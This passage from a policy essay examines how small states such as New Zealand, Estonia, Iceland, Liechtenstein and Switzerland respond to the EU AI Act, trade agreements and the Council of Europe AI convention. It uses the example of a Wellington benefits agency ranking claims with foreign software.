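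Even the protections that reach Wellington may fit badly. If the company corrects how the tool treats seasonal workers in Estonia, the correction reflects Estonian employment patterns and benefit rules. It could do nothing for a fruit picker in Hawke's Bay, or make the ranking worse. Wellington still has to test the corrected tool on its own claims.

Incident reporting works in a similar way. If the tool wrongly pushes disabled claimants down the list in Tallinn, the company must report the fault to the Estonian authorities and fix it, and would probably send the same software update to Wellington. If the fault shows up only in Wellington, the AI Act does not require anyone to report it, and the Estonian authorities may never find out.

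Slaughter and May explain that the EU's AI Act can cover a non-EU provider or deployer if people use the system's output in the EU. But officials in Wellington are ranking New Zealand claims for their own use, so the Act would rarely help those claimants.

Documents are the easiest of the missing protections to obtain. Christoph is right that a company loses little by withholding them, but sharing them also takes little extra work, because the company has to write them for Europe anyway. It may still refuse, for fear of revealing trade secrets or giving the customer grounds to sue. Wellington's best chance is to ask before it signs the contract, while the company still wants the sale.

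Nobody in Toronto can perform the agency's own duties. Somebody in Wellington has to decide how caseworkers should use the ranking, check whether they ever look at the bottom of the list, and answer a claimant who asks about a delay.

### Who has copied the AI Act?

The de jure effect has been modest so far. South Korea has gone furthest. Of the twenty jurisdictions Schwab and colleagues studied, it was the only one outside the EU to have legislated its own binding set of rules that runs from a definition of general-purpose AI to duties to assess and evaluate models.

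Even so, the Korean law differs from the EU's AI Act. CEPA, a think tank, points out that it lacks the EU's heavy checks before a product goes on sale and caps fines at about €21,000, compared with up to 7% of worldwide turnover under the AI Act. The EU also presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, while Korea's corresponding category requires 10²⁶ and adds two further tests.

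Other countries have drafted similar laws without passing them. Brazil's general AI bill has been before its congress since 2023, and Schwab and colleagues also list unpassed bills in Chile, Kenya and Nigeria that would bind providers. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* cites Chile's bill as an example of a legislature emulating the EU. Canada's bill lapsed when parliament was prorogued in January 2025. Peru has passed AI legislation that CEPA considers close to the EU's, though analysts doubt the country can enforce it.

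None of these countries has fewer than ten million people. According to CEPA, New Zealand, Singapore and Switzerland have preferred a lighter approach, as have Australia, Japan and the United Kingdom. Norway is adopting the AI Act, but through its treaty ties with the EU. So none of the small states in this group has voluntarily copied the Act.

The law itself may be part of the reason. CEPA cites scholars who find it confusing because it combines product safety checks, tests for fundamental rights and voluntary codes. Crum adds that much of the law sets out procedures and leaves the standards for later, so a government that copied the text would still lack much of what is needed to apply it. The bans are more specific, and Crum thinks other countries might well borrow them.

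Switzerland may also be counting on the de facto effect. Schwab and colleagues found only one Swiss instrument that dealt with general-purpose AI, and an expert who reviewed their findings attributed this to reliance on the AI Act's reach beyond the EU. That reliance could make sense for model safety, but it would do much less for a Swiss claimant in the same position as the one in Wellington.

### What trade agreements ask for and what they forbid

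Trade gives some governments a reason to follow the EU. Siegmann and Anderljung expected its close trading partners to be the most likely to copy its rules, because incompatible rules for high-risk systems would hinder trade. They also thought the EU might use trade rules to encourage alignment. This matters to a country whose companies export AI products, but a small state that only buys AI has no such exports to protect.

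Agreements between smaller economies require less. Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement in 2020, and South Korea joined later. Its article on AI commits the parties to "endeavour" to promote ethical and governance frameworks, and to consider internationally recognised principles such as transparency, fairness and explainability. A government could satisfy this with guidance it has already published. The article gives citizens no right to an explanation and does not oblige agencies to assess their systems, so its main use is probably to keep officials in the member countries talking to each other.

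Trade agreements can set much firmer limits on what governments may demand. Under the CPTPP, whose mostly Pacific members include New Zealand, Singapore and Canada, a member may not require access to source code (the instructions that programmers write) owned by a person from another member as a condition of importing, selling or using the software. If New Zealand made every seller of ranking software hand over its code for inspection, a seller in Toronto might be able to object.

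The clause has large gaps, however. It covers only mass-market software, excludes software for critical infrastructure, and allows source-code terms in commercially negotiated contracts. The clause's chapter does not apply to government procurement, so the agency in Wellington could still make inspection a condition of its purchase. An American company would also have difficulty relying on the clause, because the United States is not a member.

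The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada also protects algorithms expressed in source code. But it lets a regulator or court demand access for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case. That wording seems better suited to following up a known failure than to checking every product before sale. Source code may matter less for AI than for older software, because officials cannot tell from the code alone how a trained model treats a claim. They can learn a lot by running sample claims through the system.

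American pressure is harder to measure because much of it happens outside treaties. Crum describes a US government that identifies closely with its technology companies and pushes back against the EU's digital rules. In June 2025, Canada dropped a tax on digital services two days after Donald Trump broke off trade talks over it. That August, Trump threatened new tariffs on countries with digital taxes, legislation or market rules. These events would worry any small exporting country, but the Canadian case concerned a tax on large companies, not a safeguard against harm from AI.

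The texts from 2025 are also more specific about taxes and market access than about AI. In a joint statement that August, the EU and the United States committed to addressing "unjustified digital trade barriers". They named EU laws on deforestation and carbon but not the AI Act. In the trade agreement it signed with the United States in October 2025, Malaysia agreed not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies or make access to source code a condition of doing business. It also agreed to consult the United States before entering any digital trade agreement with another country if the agreement would endanger essential American interests.

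Similar terms could affect a small state more severely than Malaysia, which has far more people. In most small states, a duty on developers of large general-purpose models would fall only on foreign firms, many of them American, so it could look like discrimination even if the rule did not mention nationality. A duty on the state's own agencies to assess the software they use is much harder to attack as a trade barrier, although it may affect which products they buy.

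### Can a small state enforce its own rules?

In *Global AI Governance*, Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer divide the world into developer states, where companies build the leading models, and deployer states, where businesses adapt and use them. They argue that even small deployer states can enforce rules on local users. A court can fine a local company without foreign help. Local firms are also less likely than a few technology giants to dominate their market, outbid the regulator for staff or hide what they are doing. Firms that obey the rules also have a reason to report competitors that break them.

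Much of this depends on having many competing deployers, as Hacker and colleagues acknowledge. A very small state may have two banks, one telephone company and one hospital. It certainly has only one benefits agency, so no rival loses customers if that agency skips its impact assessment. Hacker and colleagues also suggest private lawsuits, but claimants need lawyers and courts that can handle technical evidence. The local regulator may also have to investigate a minister's department or a former colleague.

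The argument about jurisdiction holds despite these problems. A government can instruct its own agencies, inspect their files and stop their funding, whatever the size of the country. Whether it does depends on political will and staffing.

There is some evidence that rules on deployers can work without an AI statute. Chile's consumer agency recommended that companies be open about using AI, an expert told Schwab and colleagues. Industry resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean commercial websites now identify themselves. In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI risks losing its licence. In Japan, suppliers treat a ministry's guidance as mandatory, partly because the government also buys from them. The Chilean and Japanese accounts rest largely on interviews, and all three countries are larger than most small states. Still, they suggest that soft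 guidance has more effect when the body issuing it already has power over the recipients, as a finance ministry has over the agencies it funds.

Using existing regulators also has a drawback. Schwab and colleagues point out that a duty written for another purpose keeps its original trigger. A bank may have to report fraud or a service failure, but an AI system could unfairly reject borrowers without causing either. The government would have to extend the duty to cover that kind of harm.

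Rules on deployers also cannot repair the model. If the software in Wellington treats some claimants unfairly because of how a developer trained it, the agency can stop using it or have caseworkers check every result, but cannot retrain it. Hacker and colleagues accept that small states will struggle to control developers abroad. These states lack a large market, the first of Bradford's conditions. A company will redesign a product to keep its European customers, but if a country of 400,000 people demands a special version, the company can stop selling there. It can much more easily grant a request for something it already produces for Europe.

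Hacker and colleagues suggest that deployer states should form coalitions and influence developers through international technical standards. National standards bodies usually have one vote each, so a small state has far more influence over standards than it has as a customer. But someone has to read drafts and attend meetings, often for years, and in a small administration that person may also be the only one available to check what the benefits agency has bought.

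## What happens when the rules arrive by treaty?

Some small states have agreed by treaty to apply EU law, including future laws, and most of them did so long before anyone proposed to regulate AI. In Estonia, an EU member since 2004, a government taskforce advised against a separate AI law in 2019. Estonia became subject to one anyway in 2024, when the EU adopted its AI Act.

### Estonia's plan to do without an AI law

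Estonia had been considering its own AI law. According to Invest in Estonia's *AI and the Kratt momentum*, a bill on liability for algorithms was due in parliament by June 2019, and the most discussed idea was giving algorithms a legal status similar to a company's. Estonian officials call AI applications "kratts", after a creature from Estonian folklore that does its master's work.

The report of Estonia's AI Taskforce (2019) rejected both the bill and the legal status. It argued that AI systems are tools that carry out tasks set by people, so the law could treat a system's actions as those of whoever used it. It also argued that legal status for software would create only an illusion of certainty. The taskforce opposed a central register of autonomous systems as premature and preferred open standards and voluntary information sharing.

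The taskforce's proposals for government agencies were fairly strict. An agency would be responsible for its AI system's actions and could not avoid that responsibility by blaming the developer or faulty data. If it had not done enough to ensure the system worked properly, the law would treat any damage as the agency's own wrongdoing. This would help a citizen who could show what had happened. But in discussing faulty products, the taskforce admitted that consumers might find it technically impossible to prove their case. The European Commission made a similar argument against relying on existing law.

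The taskforce mainly complained that administrative law required too much human involvement, such as signatures on documents. It wanted to drop these requirements wherever people's rights did not depend on them. Parliament has used individual statutes, including those on tax and unemployment insurance, to let the authorities issue some decisions without an official taking part. EU data protection law also applies, restricting fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person and generally letting that person reach a human and contest the result.

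### A timetable that keeps moving

The AI Act binds Estonian agencies and companies directly. It entered into force in August 2024, but its duties start in stages. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several of the dates in July 2026. The timetable now looks like this:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
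| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models; deadline for member states to appoint authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including disclosure duties for chatbots |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as public benefits, hiring and policing (originally 2 August 2026) |
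| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices (originally 2 August 2027) |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

According to the amending law, the rules were delayed mainly because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, as were the national authorities that would check them. The National Law Review warns companies not to treat the delay as a general pause, since the bans and the rules on general-purpose models were never suspended.

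The last line of the table matters most for people who depend on public services. A high-risk system in service before December 2027 is exempt until its design changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. An agency that launches a benefits tool in November 2027 could run it for more than two and a half years before most of the duties apply.

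The amendment did not postpone the Act's right to an explanation of a decision. But that right covers only high-risk systems, and the amendment postponed the rules that define them, so it is doubtful that a claimant could get much from it before December 2027.

### What Estonia asked for in Brussels

Estonia took part in deciding on this delay. On 28 November 2025, nine days after the Commission published its proposals, the Government Office (Riigikantselei) put the Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs in charge of preparing a national position, according to the instructions in *Euroopa Komisjoni digiõiguse lihtsustamise Omnibus pakett* (2025). Ten other ministries had 20 days to comment on two long bills, one on AI and one on data law.

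The cabinet approved the result on 12 February 2026, as set out in Riigikantselei's *Eesti seisukohad EL digivaldkonna lihtsustamise koondpaketi kohta (Omnibus VII)* (2026). The Commission had wanted to link the start of the high-risk duties to the completion of the standards. Estonia supported a delay but asked for fixed dates, so that agencies and companies could plan. Several of its requests can be compared with the law that followed:

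| Estonia's position | The law adopted in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Fixed dates for high-risk duties | Fixed dates |
| EU supervision of AI systems limited to cross-border and systemic risks that a member state cannot handle alone | The EU's AI Office gets exclusive power over many systems whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model, with some exceptions |
| Use of sensitive personal data to correct bias only where necessary and well protected, and not as a separate legal basis | Strict conditions, but the preamble describes the rule as a legal basis |
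| Bodies that protect fundamental rights keep their own powers to investigate | They keep them |

Estonia got much of what it asked for, though other governments may well have wanted the same things. For most EU laws, the Council needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. Estonia counts as much as any other state towards the 15 but has only about 0.3% of the population. It can do little alone, but it can persuade other governments or join a group large enough to block a law.

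Some of the requests reflect a shortage of staff. Estonia wanted data protection authorities to be able to set aside complaints that were not a priority, and asked the EU to consider the effect on smaller member states before requiring governments to publish more kinds of data. It also wanted people affected by automated decisions to keep the right to personal contact, so they could give their side and challenge the outcome. These requests concerned the data law bill, which the EU handled separately.

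### Nobody appointed to enforce it

The AI Act requires every member state to appoint two kinds of authority. A market surveillance authority investigates AI systems and acts against those that break the rules. A notifying authority approves and monitors the organisations that certify certain products. Both must be independent and have enough money, equipment and skilled staff. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks these appointments, found that Estonia had appointed neither by 17 June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. An Estonian jobseeker therefore could not tell who would enforce the Act or how many staff they would have.

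Estonia had named three bodies to protect fundamental rights, and the AI Office supervises general-purpose models for the whole EU. But by then the original bans had applied for 16 months. If an Estonian agency had used a prohibited system, a complainant would have had to rely on a regulator acting under another law, or on the courts.

*Ülevaade tehisintellekti lahenduste loomisest avaliku sektori asutustes* (2026), an overview of public-sector AI by Estonia's National Audit Office (Riigikontroll), reports that lead responsibility for AI within the government also passed from the economy ministry to the justice ministry in January 2025. This may have slowed the appointments, although other countries were late without such a change.

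Small size alone does not explain the delay. By June 2026, eight of the 15 EU members with fewer than ten million people had appointed both authorities, compared with one of the 12 larger members, Italy. Cyprus gave both jobs to its communications commissioner, and Malta used an existing digital innovation authority. A small government may find it easier to agree on who should do a job because fewer agencies want it. But an appointment is poor evidence that the chosen agency can do the job.

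### Two Estonian systems under the Act

The taskforce proposed Bürokratt in 2019 as a virtual assistant that would connect the AI applications of different agencies. The government has since developed it as a network of chatbots on public websites. Under the AI Act, a chatbot that tells people which form to fill in is not high-risk, but the agency that provides it must make sure users know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. If the chatbot composes its own text, the provider must also mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. For assistants already on the market before August 2026, the deadline for marking was 2 December.

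These duties are light, but they could grow if the system did more. A personal assistant is more useful if it can also complete an application for a benefit. If Bürokratt began to assess whether somebody qualified, that function would be high-risk, and the agency responsible for it would have to do far more than show a notice on the screen.

The Estonian Unemployment Insurance Fund uses a statistical model to estimate how likely a newly registered jobseeker is to stay unemployed. Counsellors see the estimate and can use it to decide who needs more of their time. The model is probably high-risk, like the benefits agency's ranking tool, because its estimate can affect how soon a jobseeker gets help, though the fund could argue that everyone remains eligible. The exception for narrow, preparatory tasks does not cover systems that profile individuals, so the fund could not rely on it.

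If the tool is high-risk and the fund provides it under its own name, the fund has the duties of both a provider and a deployer under the AI Act. It must manage risks, document the model and write an impact assessment. It must also assess whether the model complies with the Act, train the staff who oversee it, tell jobseekers about its use and enter the system in an EU database, most of which is public. The Act has thus given Estonia a version of the central register that the taskforce advised against.

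Because the tool was in use before December 2027, the fund may have until 2030 to do all this. If the fund retrains the model on newer data in the meantime, it will have to judge whether that is a significant change in design, which would bring the deadline forward.

The Act treats the model that advises counsellors as AI, but it can also exclude software that has more power over people. The fund decides some benefit claims automatically, and if the software that does this only applies rules people wrote, it is not AI under the Act. Estonian administrative law and data protection law then have to cover those decisions.

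Riigikontroll complains that people often describe ordinary automation as AI. It treats the ability to learn as an important mark of AI, and excludes systems that have fixed inputs and outputs and cannot adapt. This test is narrower than the Act's definition, which doesn't require a system to adapt after launch. A model that an agency trains once and never updates can still be AI under the Act if it infers from data how to produce its results. An official who used the auditors' test to decide which systems needed an impact assessment could leave that model out.

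Whether a tool counts as AI under the AI Act also matters for smaller public bodies. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) describes a tool that Estonian municipalities have used since 2018 to find people aged 16 to 26 who are neither working nor studying, so that social workers can offer help. If the tool only matches government records by fixed rules, the Act does not apply. A municipality that replaced the matching with a trained model might have to follow the same rules as a national agency.

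### Estonia writes a rule of its own

Estonia is legislating on AI even though it is an EU member. *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that on 12 November 2026 the cabinet approved a bill to let people register a code for software that acts on their behalf. The bill would amend the Public Information Act, so Estonia would still have no separate AI law.

An AI agent can compare phone plans or buy a plane ticket with its owner's credit card. According to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), the code would link the agent to a person in a shared register, where authorities could check who it was acting for. This follows the taskforce's principle that the user answers for the system, but it needs a register to work. Experts warned that the plan could create security risks and fail to achieve its aim. The government has narrowed the plan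 so that at first only individuals could register, with one agent each.

Деловые ведомости's *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026), an article in an Estonian business newspaper, reported that the ministry had allowed only 12 days for comment. It also reported that practitioners, public bodies and lawyers had criticised the bill, while other ministries had not yet commented. Estonia was preparing a new register five months after the Future of Life Institute had found that it had no authority in place for the rules it already had. A government can therefore find staff for a project that a minister wants while delaying work on an obligation from abroad.

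### Iceland and Liechtenstein: bound without a vote

Iceland and Liechtenstein, along with Norway, are outside the EU but take part in its single market through the European Economic Area (EEA). An EU law applies there only after a joint committee adds it to the EEA agreement and the three countries put it into effect at home. Their experts can contribute while the Commission prepares a law, but the countries have no vote when the Council adopts it.

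The AI Act had not completed this process by 17 June 2026, nearly two years after it entered into force in the EU. The Future of Life Institute described it as still under scrutiny for incorporation, and it applied in none of the three countries. Norway had chosen a coordinating authority and was preparing a national law, while Iceland and Liechtenstein had not named an authority.

Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway are observers on the EU's AI Board, where national representatives coordinate how the AI Act is applied. At the Board's meeting in September 2024, Iceland's representative came from its diplomatic mission in Brussels. Liechtenstein, which has about 40,000 people, was represented by its office for financial market innovation and digitalisation. These arrangements make sense for countries with few officials, but they suggest that the people involved handle AI alongside many other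 subjects.

Unlike ordinary copying, incorporation also requires negotiators to settle who will exercise the AI Office's substantial powers to investigate and fine companies in Iceland and Liechtenstein. In other fields, the EEA countries have given powers over companies to a joint body of their own, the EFTA Surveillance Authority, because they did not want EU institutions to exercise them directly.

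One advantage of the wait is that the two countries can prepare for the amended Act without having first organised around the old dates. In the meantime, an Icelandic agency that uses a high-risk system at home has no duties under the Act.

### Switzerland chooses a different treaty

Swiss voters rejected EEA membership in 1992, so Switzerland has no general obligation to adopt EU market law. In February 2025 its government, the Federal Council, decided to ratify the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. The government also decided to change Swiss law sector by sector where necessary and to limit general rules to matters central to fundamental rights, such as data protection. Switzerland signed the convention in March 2025.

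The convention is much shorter than the AI Act and leaves far more to each country. It applies to public authorities and to private organisations acting for them. A state that joins must adopt measures to:

- keep records of AI systems that could significantly affect human rights, and give affected people enough information to contest decisions that rely substantially on them
- provide an effective way to complain
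- let people know, where appropriate, that they are dealing with an AI system
- assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and test it before first use where appropriate
- consider whether some uses need a ban or a pause
- set up effective, independent oversight.

The convention has no list of high-risk uses and no fines. States report to each other on what they have done. Each state can decide whether to apply the convention's duties to other private companies or address their risks another way. The convention does not cover national defence, and a state need not apply it to activities that protect its national security.

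Swiss law already covers part of this. Since 2023, the federal data protection act has required organisations to tell people about fully automated decisions with serious consequences, and generally to let them ask for a human review. The rule would not help the deckhand whose claim an AI system put at the bottom of a benefits agency's list, because no decision was fully automated. The convention also covers decisions that people make largely on the basis of an AI system's output. If Swiss legislators follow that wording closely, they could close the gap with a fairly small amendment. They would also have to involve the cantons, which run much of Switzerland's social assistance and have their own data protection laws.

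The Swiss Federal Council told the justice department to prepare a draft law for consultation by the end of 2026, covering transparency, data protection, non-discrimination and supervision. Both chambers of parliament must then approve a bill, and 50,000 voters can demand a referendum on it. Swiss claimants are therefore unlikely to benefit from the law before the EU's high-risk duties begin in December 2027.

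### What the treaties save and what they cost

A treaty spares a small state most of the drafting. Estonia did not have to define AI, list dangerous uses or write technical standards. When the EU postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026, the new dates applied in Estonia within days, without a vote in its parliament. A country that had voluntarily copied the 2024 text would have had to notice the change and amend its own law, or enforce duties before the standards for them existed.

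EU membership also gives Estonia a regulator it could not staff itself. The Commission estimated that the AI Office would need the equivalent of 53 full-time posts for the tasks its proposal would assign. Estonia would struggle to find that many specialists to supervise large AI companies, and those companies would have little reason to listen to it. There is therefore a strong case for importing both the rule and the enforcer for general-purpose models.

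The EU does not supply anyone to check an agency's own AI systems. The amended AI Act makes concessions to small companies, such as lower fines and simpler quality management, but has no comparable exemptions for small states. The Commission must consider the needs of local public authorities when it writes guidance, but an unemployment fund serving 1.4 million people has to write the same kinds of documents as one serving 80 million. The larger fund can spread that work over many more claims.

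National choices can add to the burden. A Latvian government report proposed dividing market surveillance among 12 to 14 authorities, in a country of fewer than two million people. Each would know its own field but would also need somebody who understood AI. Åland, a self-governing part of Finland with about 30,000 inhabitants, has had to legislate separately on who enforces the Act in areas under its control. *Who Watches AI in Åland?* (Teige, 2026) reports that Åland published its law in November 2026 and that, according to Finland's Supreme Court, some questions of jurisdiction may be settled only in practice.

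The Council of Europe's convention avoids much of this burden because governments can adapt its duties to their existing institutions. Andorra and San Marino, each with fewer than 100,000 people, signed it on the day it opened for signature, as did Iceland. Countries outside Europe can also join, in most cases by invitation once the convention is in force. But a government that signs still has to write the rules its agencies will follow, work that EU members are spared. If those rules are vague, the treaty may change very little for claimants.

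## Why has New Zealand kept to existing law and guidance?

No treaty obliges New Zealand to adopt another country's AI law, so its ministers were free to decide whether to do so. New Zealand normally publishes Cabinet papers within weeks of a decision, so there is good evidence of how they chose. Between 2020 and 2025, governments led first by Labour and then by National dealt with AI through a charter, a Cabinet decision, a framework for the public service and a national strategy, none of which created a new legal duty.

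### From the charter to the strategy

The Labour-led government launched the Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand in July 2020. Signatory agencies promise to explain in plain language how algorithms inform their decisions, check their data for bias, arrange peer reviews, take account of Māori perspectives and tell people how to challenge a decision. They rate each algorithm by the likelihood and severity of the harm it could cause. They must apply the charter if the combined risk is high, should if it is moderate, and may if it is low. But signing is voluntary, agencies rate their own algorithms, and no regulator can penalise an agency that breaks its promises. The government called the charter a world first, although Canada's binding directive on automated decisions had taken effect the year before.

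In June 2024 Judith Collins, then minister of science, innovation and technology, asked a Cabinet committee to settle how the new National-led government would regulate AI. She recommended a "light-touch, proportionate and risk-based approach" that would rely on existing law rather than a separate AI Act, in a proposal that the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) published that July as *Approach to work on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The committee agreed on 26 June, according to the minutes, MBIE's *Approach and Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Winston Peters and David Seymour, who lead National's coalition partners New Zealand First and ACT, both attended.

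The Government Chief Digital Officer, who advises agencies on technology, then issued the Public Service AI Framework in early 2025. It gives agencies principles close to those of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Buddle Findlay's *Government Releases New Zealand's First AI Strategy*, a law firm's summary, reports that the officer also updated the guidance on generative AI that February and appointed an expert advisory panel in June. The officer supports agencies and shares lessons between them, but each agency decides which systems to use.

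MBIE's *New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), released that July, was the last of these documents. It confirmed the light-touch approach, but it is mainly about persuading private companies to use AI. The minister responsible, Shane Reti, left government use to a separate work programme under Collins. So the country's best-known AI document is of little use to someone whose benefit claim has been ranked by an agency's software.

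### The reasons ministers gave

Collins argued that New Zealand already had privacy, consumer and human rights laws that apply to any technology, and that Parliament could update them when necessary. AI also has so many uses that a law written around "speculated harms" might restrict harmless uses. If a problem appeared, the government could turn to voluntary guidance, industry codes, technical standards or audits. These are reasonable arguments for a country that buys most of its AI from abroad, and the EU's decision to postpone its duties for high-risk AI lends them some support.

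The argument about business confidence is weaker. Collins thought companies were slow to adopt AI partly because they did not know what rules were coming, and that a clear promise of light regulation would reassure them. A statute could also have reduced that uncertainty. The evidence came from three surveys. In one, only 28% of businesses said they had a good understanding of AI's legal and ethical implications. In another, 78% of small businesses worried that AI was developing faster than regulation. In the third, about two-thirds of New Zealanders were very concerned that people might use AI maliciously, that it might be unregulated, or that it might harm people unintentionally. A promise not to pass a law might reassure investors who fear regulation, but it does little for people who are worried about the lack of it.

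A year later, Reti put more weight on growth. MBIE's *Going for Growth* (2025), the Cabinet paper that accompanied the strategy, cites a forecast by Accenture and Microsoft that generative AI could add up to NZ$75 billion to the economy by 2038. The forecast is about the value of using generative AI, which Microsoft sells. Reti's paper does not estimate how much stricter rules would reduce companies' use of it, although the case for light regulation depends on that reduction.

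Neither paper needed a regulatory impact statement, the analysis that New Zealand ministers normally have to provide when they propose to change regulation. The reason given in 2025 was that Reti proposed no such change. The decision to leave the law alone therefore received less formal analysis than a decision to amend it would have, and officials never had to publish a comparison of New Zealand's existing position with a foreign AI law.

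When consulted in 2024, the Privacy Commissioner agreed that New Zealand did not yet need an AI law but wanted quick work on how existing law applied to AI. The committee noted this concern and recorded that agencies "may consider" it. In 2025 the Commissioner reported having seen no analysis of where existing rules worked and where they fell short. The Commissioner also cited a survey of 47 countries in which four out of five New Zealanders thought current AI regulation was inadequate, and suggested updating the Privacy Act as an achievable first step.

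### Which foreign models did officials consider?

Neither Cabinet paper mentions a foreign AI law by name. The EU had adopted its AI Act about a month before the committee met, and officials certainly knew of it. Technology's Legal Edge, a blog by the law firm DLA Piper, observed at the time that New Zealand businesses were already using the Act as a yardstick for good practice. But ministers rejected "a standalone AI Act" without saying what was wrong with the EU's or whether some part of it, such as its impact assessments for public bodies, might be worth adopting separately.

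Other countries mostly appear in the papers as competitors. Reti promised rules "no more restrictive than comparator countries in the OECD", which caps regulation but sets no minimum. The cap is loose because the paper does not list the comparators. Denmark, Finland and Ireland are small, rich OECD members, and all three are bound by the EU's AI Act. A future minister who chose them as comparators could adopt most of the Act and still keep the promise.

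According to MBIE's *Addressing barriers to AI uptake in New Zealand*, officials used AI while researching the strategy, including to consider international best practice, and then checked the results. That could save a small team a lot of time, but a summary of what other governments have adopted does not show what has worked for them.

The OECD's AI Principles were the only foreign model that ministers adopted by name. Collins described them as "common ground among New Zealand's trusted partners" and as a visible sign of the country's approach. New Zealand had already signed up to them, so the committee's decision was to promote them as a guide for its own policy.

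### What the OECD Principles ask for

The OECD adopted its AI principles in 2019 and revised them in May 2024. They set out five values for everyone who develops or uses AI and make five recommendations to governments: invest in research, support an AI industry, create an enabling policy environment, build skills and prepare for changes in the labour market, and cooperate internationally.

New Zealand used the OECD's recommendations, the half of the text about encouraging AI, as the outline of its national strategy. Reti's paper calls them "the five main principles", although the OECD uses that word for the values. The values appear in a table in the strategy and shape the guidance for businesses and agencies. New Zealand adapted the OECD's text, giving most prominence to the parts that suited a policy of growth.

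The values would ask a good deal of the benefits agency in Wellington with the ranking software. They would also leave it to settle many of the details itself:

| OECD value | What it asks of the agency | What the agency settles for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Use the tool where it helps people, including disadvantaged groups | Whether the benefits justify the tool at all |
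| Human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy | Check whether the ranking disadvantages some claimants | How large a difference between groups is acceptable |
| Transparency and explainability | Tell claimants about the ranking and let them challenge its results | How much to explain, and who hears the challenge |
| Robustness, security and safety | Test the tool, and be able to override it or switch it off | Which tests to run, and whether to publish them |
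| Accountability | Keep records and take responsibility for the results | Whom to answer to |

A regulator could settle the questions in the last column once for every agency. It could also inspect an agency that nobody had complained about, which matters when claimants don't know that a ranking exists. The OECD does not fill this role. According to Collins's paper, the principles are "soft law", which the OECD does not enforce, although it reviews members' progress and they face strong expectations to comply. Those reviews cover governments, so a claimant in Wellington cannot take a complaint to the OECD.

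The strategy presents reliance on existing law as an advantage. MBIE says that adopting the principles needs no "additional regulatory overlay", because they guide how existing law should apply to AI. That guidance can help where a law already covers the problem, but if no law gives a claimant the right to know about a ranking, the transparency principle does not create one.

New Zealand has added five Māori principles to the OECD's values, including authority over data, guardianship and collective benefit. They are the basis of *Māori Data and AI Guidance for Business*, from the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. *New Zealand created its AI Strategy and Guidance products*, an article on the OECD's AI website, describes the principles as consistent with the OECD's values but broader, because they treat data as part of a relationship between people and places. The guidance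 adapts an import to local conditions and is voluntary, like the general business guidance it accompanies.

### How existing law fills in

Existing law is stronger where a regulator has used its powers to write specific rules. The Privacy Commissioner can issue legally binding codes under the Privacy Act without waiting for Parliament. One of these, the Biometric Processing Privacy Code, applies to software that identifies or classifies people by their faces, voices or other physical features. It took effect for new systems in November 2025 and for existing ones in August 2026.

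An organisation covered by the code must check that its system works and that the benefits outweigh the risk to privacy. It must also add safeguards and tell people about the system. With some exceptions, it may not use biometrics to infer emotions or to sort people by characteristics such as ethnicity. New Zealand therefore has a binding rule on emotion recognition that covers similar uses to the EU's ban, even though it has no AI law. The code applies to most government agencies as well as companies, and people can complain to the Commissioner about a breach.

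It covers only biometrics, however. The ranking tool in Wellington uses income records and application forms, so the claimants it ranks would have to rely on a different law. The Official Information Act gives people a right to written reasons when an agency makes a decision or recommendation about them personally. A place in the ranking might count as a recommendation. But a claimant would first have to suspect that the ranking existed, and the caseworkers might not be able to explain it.

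The Commerce Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, took a lighter approach. In November 2026 it published guidance on how the Fair Trading Act and the Commerce Act, both from 1986, apply to AI. Xinhua's *New Zealand regulator issues AI guidance for businesses* (2026) reports the commission's message that a business remains accountable for results whether a person or an AI system made the decision. The commission wants boards to keep track of where their companies use AI and whether the safeguards are sufficient. The guidance adds no duties, but the commission can take companies to court under the two Acts.

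Both Acts are about trade, so they would rarely help a benefit claimant directly, but they could help the agency. If the company in Toronto exaggerated how accurately its software ranked claims, it might have broken the Fair Trading Act's rule against misleading conduct. The agency would still have to test the software to find out.

Only Parliament can close some gaps in existing law. A bill from Laura McClure, an ACT member, would ban sexual deepfakes made without consent. According to News Wire's *AI policy in New Zealand's 2026 election, party by party* (2026), it passed its first reading in May 2026 and went to a select committee. Ministers had preferred updating existing law partly because it was more agile, but this update had not become law by the November election, even though it is fairly narrow and Labour also supports it in principle.

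### Which explanation fits?

Competition is the explanation with the most direct support in the documents. Reti's promise about comparator countries is close to what the theory predicts. According to the strategy, 68% of New Zealand's small and medium-sized firms had no plans to evaluate or invest in AI, while 38% of Australia's were not planning to adopt it. Reti also wanted the strategy to show foreign investors that New Zealand welcomed AI. But this evidence all concerns companies, so it explains why ministers avoided duties on business much better than why they made no binding rules for their own agencies.

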